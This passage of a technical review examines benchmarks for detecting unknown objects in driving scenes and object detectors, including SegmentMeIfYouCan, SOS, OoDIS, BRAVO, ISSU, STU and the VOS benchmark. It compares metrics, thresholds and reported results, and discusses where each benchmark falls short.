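| MSP | 28.0 / 72.0 / 5.9 | 15.7 / 16.6 / 6.9 |
| ODIN | 33.1 / 71.7 / 6.0 | 21.2 / 15.4 / 10.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 / 87.0 / 2.9 | 20.9 / 13.1 / 5.5 |
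| Embedding density | 37.5 / 70.8 / 9.2 | 0.8 / 46.4 / 2.4 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 / 25.9 / 12.9 | 37.2 / 4.7 / 9.5 |
| Road inpainting | not tested | 52.6 / 47.1 / 40.2 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 / 61.9 / 11.5 | 70.3 / 3.1 / 40.4 |
| Maximized entropy | 85.5 / 15.0 / 34.5 | 85.1 / 0.8 / 54.2 |

Embedding density estimates how probable a pixel's features are under the Cityscapes training data. Image resynthesis generates a new picture from the predicted class map and flags differences from the original, assuming that the network will redraw an unknown object badly. SynBoost adds measures of the network's uncertainty to this comparison. Road inpainting repaints patches of road from their surroundings and flags the patches that changed.

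Maximized entropy is a form of outlier exposure. Its outliers are images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, without those that show Cityscapes classes. The anomaly score of a pixel is the entropy

s(i) = −(p_i(1) log p_i(1) + … + p_i(K) log p_i(K))

which is highest when all K classes are equally likely. Robin Chan had developed this method with two colleagues, one of whom also worked on the benchmark. The paper's running text gives its F1 on RoadAnomaly21 as 49%, but that is the average sIoU; the F1 in the results table is 34.5%.

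The methods from image classification did poorly, though their AuPRC values are hard to compare between tracks because chance levels differ. MSP scored 28.0% on RoadAnomaly21, only about twice the chance level of 14.4%, and 15.7% on RoadObstacle21, about 50 times chance. Its component F1 was below 7% on both tracks.

Covariate shift can greatly reduce a method's score. Embedding density had an AuPRC of 61.7% on LostAndFound-NoKnown but 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, even though obstacles cover the same share of the image in both. The Mahalanobis distance fell from 55.0% to 20.9%. LostAndFound's roads look like those in Cityscapes, but the gravel, cracks and wet leaves in RoadObstacle21 are new to the network, so a method that measures familiarity flags them along with the obstacles. Testing only on LostAndFound would therefore greatly overestimate how well both methods work on other roads.

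Maximized entropy did well on both tracks, but its results also varied with the type of anomaly. On RoadAnomaly21 its AuPRC was 92.2% for images with only animals, 79.0% for those with only vehicles, and 51.6% for those with other things such as cones and tents. The MSP's AuPRC varied much less, at 25.2%, 30.2% and 26.1%. The most likely explanation is that COCO contains many animals, so the network had learned to be uncertain about the most common kind of test anomaly. The size of the gap is uncertain because the last group has only 11 images.

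Scores on RoadObstacle21 vary even more between scenes. Maximized entropy reached 98.6% on gravel and 94.8% on grey asphalt, but 64.3% on a motorway and 43.2% where the sun reflected off a wet road. The dataset also has 85 images taken at night and in snowstorms, but the main results exclude them because the conditions differ so much from the training data. Maximized entropy scored 41.0% on the night images and 30.5% on the snow images.

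### Results in 2025 and 2026

Scores on the obstacle track have since risen a great deal. The table shows RoadObstacle21 results, in percent, collected by Shoeb and colleagues. Their F1 values are lower than the original paper's for the same methods (48.5% instead of 54.2% for maximized entropy), so they are comparable only with one another.

| Method | Trained with outliers | AuPRC | FPR@95 | Component F1 |
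|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR | yes | 92.0 | 0.20 | 78.4 |
| UNO | yes | 93.2 | 0.16 | 77.7 |
| EAM | yes | 92.9 | 0.52 | 75.6 |
| Mask2Anomaly | yes | 93.2 | 0.20 | 68.2 |
| RbA | yes | 95.1 | 0.08 | 57.4 |
| UEM | yes | 94.4 | 0.10 | 43.3 |
| PixOOD | no | 88.9 | 0.30 | 50.8 |
| RbA | no | 87.9 | 3.33 | 50.4 |
| Maximized entropy | yes | 85.1 | 0.75 | 48.5 |
| MSP | no | 15.7 | 16.60 | 6.3 |
| PEBAL | yes | 5.0 | 12.68 | 5.5 |

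Four of the six methods with the highest AuPRC (RbA, Mask2Anomaly, UNO and EAM) use Mask2Former, a type of network that doesn't classify pixels one by one. It proposes a set of masks and gives each mask n a strength m_n(i) at every pixel i and a probability p_n(k) for every class k, with an extra option for "no known class". RbA first adds up how strongly the masks claim a pixel for each class:

q_i(k) = p_1(k)·m_1(i) + … + p_N(k)·m_N(i)

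and then scores the pixel by

s(i) = −(tanh q_i(1) + … + tanh q_i(K))

Suppose a mask that is 98% "car" covers a pixel with strength 0.95. Then q for "car" is 0.93, and if no other mask covers the pixel, its score is −0.73. A pixel on a tree stump, where q totals only 0.1 across the known classes, scores about −0.1, which makes it more anomalous. An ordinary softmax over the known classes can't produce such a low total, because its probabilities always sum to one.

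Pixel-level and component-level metrics now rank different methods first. RbA has the highest AuPRC and flags only about 650 pixels of free road per image when it finds 95% of the obstacle pixels. But LR scores 21 points higher on component F1. False regions account for much of that gap, with an average PPV of 81.9% for LR and 59.1% for RbA. LR uses features from Segment Anything, a network that outlines whole objects, so it tends to flag an object as one piece. F1 is probably more relevant to deciding whether a car should brake, since 650 false pixels could be one harmless blot or a dozen apparent obstacles.

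PEBAL scored 92.1% on FS Static, where the anomalies are pasted objects, but only 5.0% on RoadObstacle21. Pasting alone can't explain the drop, because the roads in RoadObstacle21 differ from Cityscapes in other ways too. Still, the drop shows that a result on synthetic anomalies can be a poor guide to performance on real ones.

RoadAnomaly21 remains harder than RoadObstacle21 at the component level. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), the detector VL-Anomaly had the best F1 of the methods compared on RoadAnomaly21, but this was only 48.7%, against 70.1% on RoadObstacle21. VL-Anomaly builds on Mask2Anomaly and improved its AuPRC on RoadAnomaly21 by 6.4 points, mostly by raising fewer false alarms in ordinary background. On RoadObstacle21 it improved F1 by only 0.3 points, about the effect of finding two more of the 388 obstacles.

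Shoeb and colleagues consider the existing datasets saturated. That is fair for AuPRC on the obstacle track, where several methods score between 92% and 95%, but less convincing for component F1, which is still below 80% on that track and below 50% on the anomaly track in the 2026 comparison.

### A threshold chosen with the test labels

AuPRC needs no threshold, but component F1 does, because someone has to decide which pixels form a region. By default, the benchmark chooses the threshold δ that gives the best F1 over pixels:

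δ* = the δ that maximises 2 · precision(δ) · recall(δ) / (precision(δ) + recall(δ))

The benchmark calculates precision and recall from the private test labels, so every detector gets a nearly ideal threshold for these images. An engineer would not have that threshold on the road.

Chan and colleagues defend their choice of threshold, δ*, by testing others. For most methods, δ* gave a component F1 close to the best possible, and the largest losses were 2.8 points on RoadAnomaly21 and 4.1 on RoadObstacle21. This shows that comparing methods at δ* is fairly even, but not how they would score with a threshold chosen on other images. Shoeb and colleagues point out that some methods work only within a narrow range of thresholds. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had earlier found ODIN similarly sensitive on image classifiers.

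The choice of threshold can also matter when a detector misses some pixels completely. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, LR had the best component F1, at 72.6%, but an FPR@95 of 100%. The FPR@95 is probably this high because Segment Anything outlines only what a prompt points to. If more than 5% of the obstacle pixels never get a mask and all have the lowest score, the only threshold that finds 95% of the obstacle pixels flags the entire road.

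The benchmark's default procedure also deletes predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels on the anomaly track and 50 pixels on the obstacle track. Chan and colleagues say they based these limits on the smallest true components, yet they report smallest components of 122 and 18 pixels, so the procedure would delete even a perfect outline of such an object. Shoeb and colleagues object that the rule undervalues methods that find small obstacles and does not penalize methods for scattered small false alarms.

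The 2021 results support the second objection much more strongly than the first. Without the rule, maximized entropy found no more obstacles at τ = 0.5, and road inpainting found only four more. But the number of false regions from maximized entropy rose from 158 to 758. Average F1 fell from 54.2% to 30.3% for maximized entropy, from 40.2% to 9.3% for road inpainting, and from 40.4% to 19.2% for SynBoost. On RoadAnomaly21, the rule made little difference to most methods. Developers may submit their own regions instead of using the default procedure, so a high F1 can reflect good post-processing as well as a good anomaly score.

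### Extra training data

SegmentMeIfYouCan allows any network and any training data, including outliers and images that prepare the network for other roads, though Chan and colleagues recommend a network trained on Cityscapes. This freedom suits a contest to find the best system, since a carmaker would use whatever data helps, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to which scoring rule is best.

Training with outliers can improve results by more than the differences between methods. It raises RbA's AuPRC on RoadObstacle21 by 7 points and lowers its FPR@95 from 3.33% to 0.08%. Shoeb and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, using the same network, DINOv2 features and entropy score with and without outliers. Training on COCO outliers raised the component F1 on RoadObstacle21 from 15.0% to 38.9%, and the AuPRC on LostAndFound-NoKnown from 36.9% to 85.4%. They also note that developers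 use different outlier collections and that little research has examined how the choice affects results.

Neither track measures how much outlier training lowers accuracy on known classes. In experiments by Shoeb and colleagues, it lowered the average IoU on the known Cityscapes classes by 1.6 points for maximized entropy and 2.5 points for RbA. Known objects are far more common on the road than unknown ones, so a small loss on pedestrians and cars could outweigh a large gain on unknown objects such as tree stumps. UEM avoids the loss by leaving the original network unchanged and adding a separate module for anomalies.

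### Small test sets and safety claims

RoadAnomaly21's hundred images can't represent everything that might turn up on a road. Its largest object makes up roughly 3% to 7% of all anomalous pixels, depending on how many images have the higher of the dataset's two resolutions. Missing that object could account for all of the 5% of anomalous pixels that a method can miss at the FPR@95 threshold. Component counts are steadier but still uncertain. Maximized entropy found 147 of the 262 components at τ = 0.5, or 56%, with a margin of error of about 6 points even if every component were independent. On RoadObstacle21, the same obstacle can appear in up to six images of one sequence, so the 388 components aren't all independent tests.

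Some papers report results only on the public validation sets, which are even smaller. The anomaly set has 10 images with 16 anomalous components, and the obstacle set has 30 images with 45 obstacles. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, compares methods on these sets. Validation scores can differ greatly from test scores. In 2021, road inpainting had an AuPRC of 90.4% on the validation obstacles but 52.6% on the test images, and image resynthesis had 76.4% on the validation anomalies but 52.3% on the test ones. Chan and colleagues provided the validation images for checking that a submission works and advised against tuning on them.

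They also warned that readers may mistake the scores for safety guarantees. They wrote that the benchmark can't certify that a method is fit for use on the road, that its datasets are far from covering every type of anomaly, and that researchers may overfit to it even without seeing the labels.

The scores don't measure several practical requirements. The obstacle track supplies the outline of the road, but a car must find the road itself, and an error in doing so could hide an obstacle. Speed doesn't affect the scores either. On the graphics card used in 2021, the MSP took 1.2 seconds per image and the Mahalanobis distance took more than a minute. RbA, UNO and EAM use a network with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical to run in real time in a car.

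The test images also all come from scenes that contain an anomaly or obstacle. At the default threshold and τ = 0.5, maximized entropy produced 158 false regions in 327 obstacle images, about one for every two images. On an ordinary drive, almost every frame shows a clear road, so false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Without images of clear roads, neither AuPRC nor component F1 measures how often a car would brake unnecessarily.

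## Road-scene benchmarks since SegmentMeIfYouCan

Later benchmarks test some of what SegmentMeIfYouCan left out. SegmentMeIfYouCan scores each photograph on its own, lets a detector report several neighbouring objects as one, and uses only camera images. Its main results exclude images taken at night or in snow.

### Video

A car's camera records an obstacle in many frames as the car approaches, and a detector may find the obstacle in some frames and miss it in others. *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution Objects* (Maag, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced street videos for measuring this. Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS) has 20 real videos with 13 kinds of object, such as bags, umbrellas and scooters. In each video the car drives towards the obstacle from 20 metres away. The camera recorded 25 frames per second, and annotators outlined the obstacles in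 every eighth frame, which gave 1,129 labelled frames.

CARLA-WildLife (CWL) has 26 videos from a driving simulator, showing 18 kinds of object. A third set, Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences (WOS), has 44 real videos, mostly of moving objects such as dogs and rolling balls. Maag and colleagues released WOS without labels, but *OoDIS* lists 938 test frames for it and 1,210 for CWL. SOS uses a labelling rule close to that of RoadObstacle21. An obstacle must not belong to any Cityscapes class, and everything outside the road is void.

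The main tracking measure is multiple object tracking accuracy:

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity changes) / true objects

The counts cover all labelled frames, so an object visible in 100 of them counts 100 times. An identity change occurs when the tracker gives the same object a new number. If the tracker misses this object in 20 frames, reports 40 false objects and changes the object's number twice, MOTA is 38%. Maag and colleagues also call an object "mostly tracked" if the tracker follows it for at least 80% of its frames, and "mostly lost" if the tracker follows it for less than 20%.

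Their own system finds obstacles with maximized entropy, uses a second classifier to discard likely false regions, and links the remaining regions from frame to frame by overlap and distance. Its AuPRC was 79.5% on CWL and 85.6% on SOS, about the same as maximized entropy's 85.1% on RoadObstacle21. Tracking was much weaker, with a MOTA of 31% on SOS when the second classifier was trained on other SOS videos. Identity changes caused only 6 of the 69 lost points, so the system's main problem was finding the obstacles without raising false alarms. It mostly tracked 10 of the 26 obstacles and mostly lost 3. Training the second classifier on the simulated videos instead reduced component F1 on SOS from 50.3% to 35.8%.

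With the better classifier, component F1 on SOS fell from 50% for obstacles 4 to 8 metres away to 30% for those 16 to 20 metres away. At 50 km/h a car covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, so early detections are the most useful, but the tracking measures don't give them extra weight. At constant speed, a tracker that finds an obstacle at 20 metres and loses it at 10 gets about the same score as one that first finds it at 10.

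Tracking can also help engineers collect new objects from recorded drives. Maag and colleagues grouped detected regions by appearance. When they kept only regions tracked over several frames, the average number of object types per group on SOS fell from 2.5 to 1.8. *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (2023) uses the same three video sets to test searches by object name.

### Separate objects

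*OoDIS* adds object labels to 787 existing test images: 100 from RoadAnomaly21, 412 from RoadObstacle21 and 275 from FS Lost & Found. Every unknown object gets its own number, even in a flock of sheep or a stack of boxes, so the 262 connected regions in RoadAnomaly21 became 739 objects.

These labels change how a detector is scored when it merges two neighbouring obstacles. In the earlier example, a detector flags two obstacles and the gap between them as one region. Each obstacle scores 0.98 under sIoU, which leaves out the other obstacle's pixels. An instance metric compares the region with each obstacle separately and lets it match only one. The IoU with either is only 0.495, so at a threshold of 0.5 the detector has missed two objects and raised one false alarm. If one obstacle were much larger, the region would match it and only the smaller one would count as missed.

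A system that has to predict how two sheep will move needs to know that there are two, because they can walk off in different directions. Chan and colleagues' argument that a car doesn't need to count obstacles therefore works for stationary objects such as boxes, but not for animals.

The metric is average precision (AP), calculated over objects instead of pixels, so a small, distant object counts as much as one that fills half the image. Each predicted object has a confidence, and varying the minimum confidence gives a precision-recall curve. AP is the area under that curve, averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

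UGainS, which finds suspicious pixels with RbA and outlines the objects with Segment Anything, did best of the three methods tested. Its AP was 25.2% overall and 11.4% on RoadAnomaly21. Mask2Anomaly reached 13.7% overall and 17.2% on RoadObstacle21, where its AuPRC had been 93.2% and its component F1 68.2%. AP is on a different scale from those two metrics, and the *OoDIS* version of RoadObstacle21 has more images, so the drop doesn't measure how much worse the method performed. But even at the loosest IoU threshold, 0.5, Mask2Anomaly's AP on that version was only 28.4%.

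Both methods did worst on small objects. For objects under 1,000 pixels, UGainS had an AP of 8.5% and Mask2Anomaly 1.3%. For objects over 10,000 pixels, Mask2Anomaly did better, with 32.2% compared with 17.4% for UGainS. Scoring boxes instead of outlines lowered the overall AP of UGainS to 11.1%.

### Bad weather and unfamiliar streets

Fog or an unfamiliar city changes how the whole scene looks, so a detector may flag the scene as well as the obstacle. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a challenge that combined real images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness with images from SegmentMeIfYouCan and 1,793 altered Cityscapes images. Of the altered images, 656 contain artificial objects from 26 classes that the networks had not learned. The others have raindrops on the lens, light flares, or random backgrounds for the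 road and pavement.

The BRAVO index is

2 × S × O / (S + O)

where S combines the accuracy on known classes with how well the network's confidence predicts its own errors, and O combines AuPRC, AUROC and FPR@95 for unknown objects. Only the SegmentMeIfYouCan images and those with artificial objects count towards O. The index therefore rewards a system that copes with fog and also finds unknown objects, but a method gets no credit for finding an unknown object in the fog images.

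The winner had an index of 77.9, with S at 69.8 and O at 88.1. It put a single linear layer on top of DINOv2, used the MSP as its score, and reached an AuPRC of 81.7% for unknown objects. The choice of network made a large difference. With the same kind of layer and score, a small transformer pretrained as DINOv2 reached 58.9%, and one of the same size pretrained on ImageNet-1k reached 30.0%. The MSP's poor results in 2021 may therefore have been due as much to the networks as to the score. DINOv2's training images could also have included many of the "unknown" objects.

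RbA, one of the strongest methods on RoadObstacle21, had an index of only 37.7, while SegFormer, an ordinary segmentation network, reached 47.1. RbA was better at finding unknown objects (59.2 against 49.2), but its S was much lower (27.7 against 45.3). A second track allowed training on several street datasets instead of Cityscapes alone, and its best index, 62.6, was lower than the first track's.

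*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojir and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of place, light and camera more directly. Its dataset, ISSU, comes from Indian roads and has 3,436 training images, 762 validation images, 980 test photographs and 1,140 labelled test frames from dashcam videos. An object counts as anomalous if it fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes and lies on the road or within two metres of it. Unknown objects that are common in India, such as auto-rickshaws, are labelled void instead, although RoadAnomaly21 counts rickshaws as anomalies.

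Laskar and colleagues tested the effect of place by training each method once on the Indian images and once on Cityscapes, then running both versions on the same test images. They used the dashcam videos to test the effect of a cheaper camera. The table gives AuPRC and then FPR@95, in percent. RbA and UNO were trained with outliers, unlike PixOOD.

| Method and area scored | Photographs, trained on India | Photographs, trained on Cityscapes | Dashcam, trained on India | Dashcam, trained on Cityscapes |
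|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA, whole image | 79.1 / 3.9 | 56.4 / 80.7 | 37.7 / 29.4 | 24.6 / 91.6 |
| UNO, whole image | 71.4 / 3.0 | 55.5 / 93.0 | 30.4 / 89.7 | 37.2 / 92.4 |
| PixOOD, whole image | 20.3 / 39.4 | 11.4 / 73.7 | 6.2 / 56.5 | 4.8 / 80.7 |
| RbA, road only | 95.8 / 1.7 | 76.1 / 68.9 | 57.2 / 33.7 | 37.9 / 87.9 |
| UNO, road only | 94.0 / 1.2 | 66.3 / 90.8 | 56.1 / 92.3 | 49.1 / 90.5 |
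| PixOOD, road only | 93.1 / 4.3 | 92.3 / 5.1 | 83.1 / 10.1 | 84.3 / 10.8 |

Training on images from another country raised RbA's FPR@95 from 3.9% to 80.7%, but with a threshold that flags 5% of the normal pixels, the version trained on Cityscapes still found 79% of the anomalous ones. The network assigned most of the rest to known classes with high confidence, so a threshold low enough to catch them also flags most of the normal pixels.

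When only the road area was scored, PixOOD's performance barely dropped with the change of country, and it had the best AuPRC of the three in every column but the first. It had ranked behind both RbA and UNO on RoadObstacle21, so that ranking was a poor guide to choosing a detector for a new country. PixOOD uses DINOv2 features and the other two don't, which may explain its stability better than its scoring rule does. Outside the road area, it flags too much clutter to be of much use.

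The comparison between cameras is less controlled than the one between places because the dashcam clips show different scenes and anomalies fill a smaller share of their pixels (1.2% versus 2.2%). A smaller share lowers AuPRC even for an equally good detector. FPR@95 doesn't depend on that share, and it rose for all three methods trained on Indian images.

Rain, fog and low light had a similar effect to a change of country. On the Indian photographs, RbA's AuPRC fell only from 79.6% by day to 75.4% in these conditions, but its FPR@95 rose from 3.4% to 74.4%. There are only 132 such photographs, so a few large objects could account for much of the rise.

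Unlike SegmentMeIfYouCan, ISSU also measures how much false alarms harm the recognition of known classes. Its open IoU is the usual IoU for known classes, but it also counts known pixels flagged as anomalous and anomalous pixels labelled as a known class as errors. RbA trained on Indian photographs had an IoU of 72.9% and an open IoU of 67.8% at the threshold that finds 95% of anomalous pixels. The version trained on Cityscapes had an IoU of 57.5% and an open IoU of 11.9%.

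The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) compares the best results on several benchmarks. When only the road area was evaluated, the best AuPRC was 95.1% on RoadObstacle21 and 95.8% on the ISSU photographs. The best component F1 was 75.0% on RoadObstacle21, 53.6% on SOS and 41.5% on ISSU. Finding nearly all the right pixels is evidently much easier than producing clean regions, especially on a crowded road.

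### LiDAR

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points instead of a picture. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded 70 drives past unknown objects with a 128-beam LiDAR and eight cameras. They placed the objects on the road in 68 drives and came across others in ordinary traffic in the remaining two. The test set has 8,022 scans from 51 drives, and the validation set has 1,960 scans from 19 drives.

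A point is anomalous if it belongs to an object that could endanger the car and is absent from the training data. The scoring excludes points that annotators left unlabelled because they were doubtful. It also excludes objects that have fewer than five points or are more than 50 metres away, although the labels reach 150 metres. A scan has around 100,000 points, of which a few dozen are anomalous, so random guessing would give an AuPRC well below 0.1%.

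For whole objects, STU uses two metrics that differ only in how they treat false alarms. A prediction finds an object if their IoU is above 0.5. With TP, FP and FN as the found, false and missed objects,

panoptic quality (PQ) = average IoU of found objects × 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

unknown quality (UQ) = average IoU of found objects × TP / (TP + FN)

The table shows four of the five methods that Nekrasov and colleagues adapted from camera images. All values are percentages except those in the last column, which gives the number of false objects per true object. This number is calculated as 2R/F − R − 1, where R is the published recall and F is the published F1 over objects.

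| Method | AuPRC | FPR@95 | UQ | PQ | False objects per true object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | 5.2 | 58.1 | 14.2 | 8.8 | 2 |
| Training on ignored objects as an extra class | 3.9 | 78.6 | 14.9 | 6.9 | 3 |
| RbA | 0.8 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 14 |
| Highest logit | 1.0 | 81.5 | 21.7 | 1.8 | 23 |

The highest-logit method ranks best by UQ because it finds the most objects, but worst by PQ because it also reports 23 false objects for every real one. Nekrasov and colleagues therefore prefer PQ for anomalies.

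RbA without outlier training had an AuPRC of 87.9% on RoadObstacle21 but only 0.8% on this benchmark. Some of that drop comes from the much lower chance level, and RbA was also running on a network it wasn't designed for. However, its FPR@95 was 100%, and that metric doesn't depend on the chance level. The networks often labelled large unknown objects as pedestrians or vehicles with high confidence. In one scan, a chair on the road was labelled "other vehicle".

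Later papers have developed detectors specifically for LiDAR and tested them on STU, including *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). The 2026 paper also tests on SemanticKITTI, an older set of street scans, treating its "other-structure" and "other-object" classes as unknown. Results from this second test need some caution because Nekrasov and colleagues found that detectors react strongly to objects that appear in the training scans but are ignored during training. They excluded such objects from STU's scoring because they could distort the results.

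### False alarms on ordinary drives

None of these benchmarks measures how often a detector raises a false alarm during hours of normal driving. In every SOS video, the camera approaches an obstacle. Laskar and colleagues cut the ISSU clips so that the anomaly is visible in the first and last frames. *OoDIS* reuses images chosen for their unknown objects. BRAVO includes street scenes in bad weather but excludes them from its score for detecting unknown objects. STU uses its two drives without anomalies only to train networks and test them on known classes.

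The recordings are also short. At 25 frames per second, the SOS videos total about 6 minutes and the ISSU clips about 14. A detector with one single-frame false region per 1,000 frames would look excellent on either dataset, but it would raise a false alarm every 40 seconds.

The benchmarks also don't measure how detection errors affect driving. All the metrics score pixels, points, objects or tracks, and none of the benchmarks passes a detector's output to a system that brakes or steers. A false detection that lasts one frame may do no harm, while one that persists could stop the car on a motorway. Missing a plastic bag matters less than missing a concrete block, but the metrics don't account for this.

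Measuring false alarms would need far less labelling than the existing benchmarks, because every alarm on a road known to be clear is false. Suitable recordings probably exist already, because Nekrasov and colleagues recorded several hours of driving to get STU's two natural sequences and marked the moments when an object appeared on the road.

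## Benchmarks for object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence. It proposes about a thousand boxes per image and discards those below a confidence threshold. Training teaches it to find the listed classes and to treat everything else as background. This makes OOD detection harder to test than in classification or segmentation. A classifier gives an answer for every image and a segmentation network for every pixel, but a detector can miss an unknown object entirely, which leaves no box to score.

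A detector that has no moose class may label a moose as a horse, draw a box that an OOD score then marks as unknown, or draw no box, so that the moose counts as background. When the detector is used in a car, a missing box can be as dangerous as a wrong label, but software that counts horses in a field works best if it ignores the moose. A benchmark therefore has to count each outcome separately.

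### Open-set tests and their metrics

Dhamija and colleagues (2020) first formalised open-set detection in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection: Open Set*, according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025). They were concerned that detectors report unknown objects as known ones, often with high confidence. In open-set detection, the test images show known and unknown objects together, with labelled boxes for both. Researchers usually train on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and test on COCO images, but they have built several such tests and none has become standard. Open-set detectors typically have an extra "unknown" class, which they learn from real or automatically generated examples.

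Suppose the test images contain N labelled unknown objects. A box covers an object if their IoU is above 0.5. Let F be the number of unknown objects that the system boxes and marks as unknown, M the number it boxes but labels as a known class, and I the number it ignores, so that N = F + M + I. The main metrics are

unknown recall = F / N

unknown precision = F / (all boxes marked unknown)

absolute open-set error (AOSE) = M

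wilderness impact (WI) = M / K

where K is the number of known detections. If C of these K detections are correct, the detector's precision is C / K without unknown objects and C / (K + M) with them. WI is the first precision divided by the second, minus one. For example, if 90 of 100 known detections are correct and the detector also labels 20 unknown objects as known, precision falls from 90% to 75% and WI is 0.2.

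Absolute open-set error (AOSE) and wilderness impact (WI) both depend on how many unknown objects the benchmark contains. Montoya and colleagues therefore divide AOSE by the number of unknown objects and call the result the normalised open-set error (nOSE). The share of unknown objects that the detector ignores is then 1 − unknown recall − nOSE. This share matters because a detector that reports nothing has an AOSE of zero even though it misses every unknown object.

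Open-set metrics require complete labels. If a detector correctly marks a lamp as unknown but nobody labelled the lamp, the detection counts as a false alarm. It is also unclear what should count as an object, since a door handle or a shirt button could qualify. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) includes tests that restrict unknown classes to one broad group, such as animals or vehicles, which makes it easier to decide what counts.

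### The VOS benchmark

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test that needs no annotated boxes around unknown objects. Du and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on either PASCAL VOC or the driving dataset BDD100K. They took OOD images from COCO and from OpenImages, a large labelled photograph collection, and reported checking by hand that none of these images showed a training class. If that is right, every box the detector predicts on an OOD image is a mistake. The benchmark therefore counts all predicted boxes on OOD images as OOD and all those on ID test images as ID, and calculates AUROC and FPR@95 over boxes instead of images.

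Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) creates artificial outliers during training. It models the features of each known class as a Gaussian distribution, samples points that are unlikely under that distribution, and trains the detector to separate these points from real objects by their energy score. In the paper that introduced VOS, with PASCAL VOC as ID and COCO as OOD, its FPR@95 was 47.5%, compared with 56.9% for the energy score on an ordinary detector.

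Researchers still use the benchmark. The table shows FPR@95 followed by AUROC, both in percent, from *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026). SAFE trains a small network on the features of an unchanged detector. PLUM, the paper's own method, measures a Mahalanobis distance on features from inside the box and needs no extra training.

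| Method | VOC vs COCO | VOC vs OpenImages | BDD100K vs COCO | BDD100K vs OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.0 / 83.2 | 74.6 / 81.4 | 80.8 / 75.9 | 79.0 / 77.1 |
| Energy | 57.4 / 83.6 | 59.7 / 82.6 | 60.0 / 77.5 | 56.0 / 79.2 |
| VOS | 46.4 / 89.6 | 54.4 / 85.7 | 45.9 / 86.5 | 37.0 / 88.7 |
| SAFE | 51.1 / 78.6 | 24.0 / 90.7 | 23.9 / 92.0 | 14.0 / 95.3 |
| PLUM | 44.2 / 91.5 | 29.3 / 94.5 | 24.4 / 95.1 | 13.9 / 97.5 |

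PLUM has an AUROC of 97.5% on the OpenImages photographs. The calculation includes only the boxes that the detector reports, so it doesn't measure what share of all the unknown objects PLUM finds.

### Ignored objects

Suppose two detectors see the same ten unknown objects, and each uses an OOD score whose threshold accepts 95% of its ID boxes.

| Invented example | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
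| Unknown objects ignored | 8 | 0 |
| Boxed and marked unknown | 2 | 8 |
| Boxed and accepted as a known class | 0 | 2 |
| **FPR@95** | **0 / 2 = 0%** | **2 / 10 = 20%** |
| **Unknown recall** | **2 / 10 = 20%** | **8 / 10 = 80%** |
| **nOSE** | **0 / 10 = 0%** | **2 / 10 = 20%** |

Detector A has a perfect FPR@95 because the calculation excludes the eight objects it misses. It also gives no unknown object a known label, so someone who only wants to avoid wrong labels could reasonably prefer it. But FPR@95 does not reliably indicate the number of wrong labels either. A third detector that boxed two of the objects and accepted one as a known class would have an FPR@95 of 50%, with half as many wrong labels as B.

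Montoya and colleagues found that ignored objects are common in the real benchmark. The Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC produced no boxes on 36% of the COCO images and 27% of the OpenImages images. The one trained on BDD100K produced none on 45% and 59%, respectively, so more than half of the OpenImages images had no effect on the BDD100K scores.

The confidence threshold determines which detected objects are used to test the OOD score. The benchmark sets it using only ID data, at 0.57 for PASCAL VOC and 0.40 for BDD100K. According to Montoya and colleagues, the threshold is usually the value that gives the best mean average precision (mAP), the average precision averaged over the known classes. A lower threshold would include more unknown objects in the test, along with more false boxes.

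A box can also count as OOD without covering any object. Rejecting a "car" detection on an empty wall is correct, but it doesn't show that the system can find unknown objects.

### Known and unknown objects from different sources

Each image in the VOS benchmark contains only ID boxes or only OOD boxes, and the two kinds of image come from different collections. As in the early CIFAR tests, a method can therefore do better by detecting differences between the collections. Those differences are no help when a known car and an unknown object appear in the same street image.

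Lee and colleagues tested whether PLUM's score depends on the surroundings of objects by replacing each detected box with a random box of the same size from a part of the same image without detections. A score that depends only on objects should not separate one dataset's background boxes from the other's, so its AUROC should be about 50%. The AUROC was within 6 points of 50% in three of the four dataset pairings but was 73.5% with PASCAL VOC and OpenImages, so the surroundings may account for part of PLUM's 94.5% on that pairing.

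An analysis by Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi found that most of VOS's advantage disappeared when the ID and OOD objects both came from COCO. Similarly, in image classification, ODIN's advantage over the MSP had almost disappeared on held-out CIFAR-100 classes.

### Wrongly labelled boxes

Known objects remained in the OOD images despite the manual check by Du and colleagues. Montoya and colleagues found people or parts of people in 106 images, dining tables in 142 and other PASCAL VOC classes in 4. The tables are easy to miss in the labels because annotators often labelled the food, glasses and cutlery but not the table underneath.

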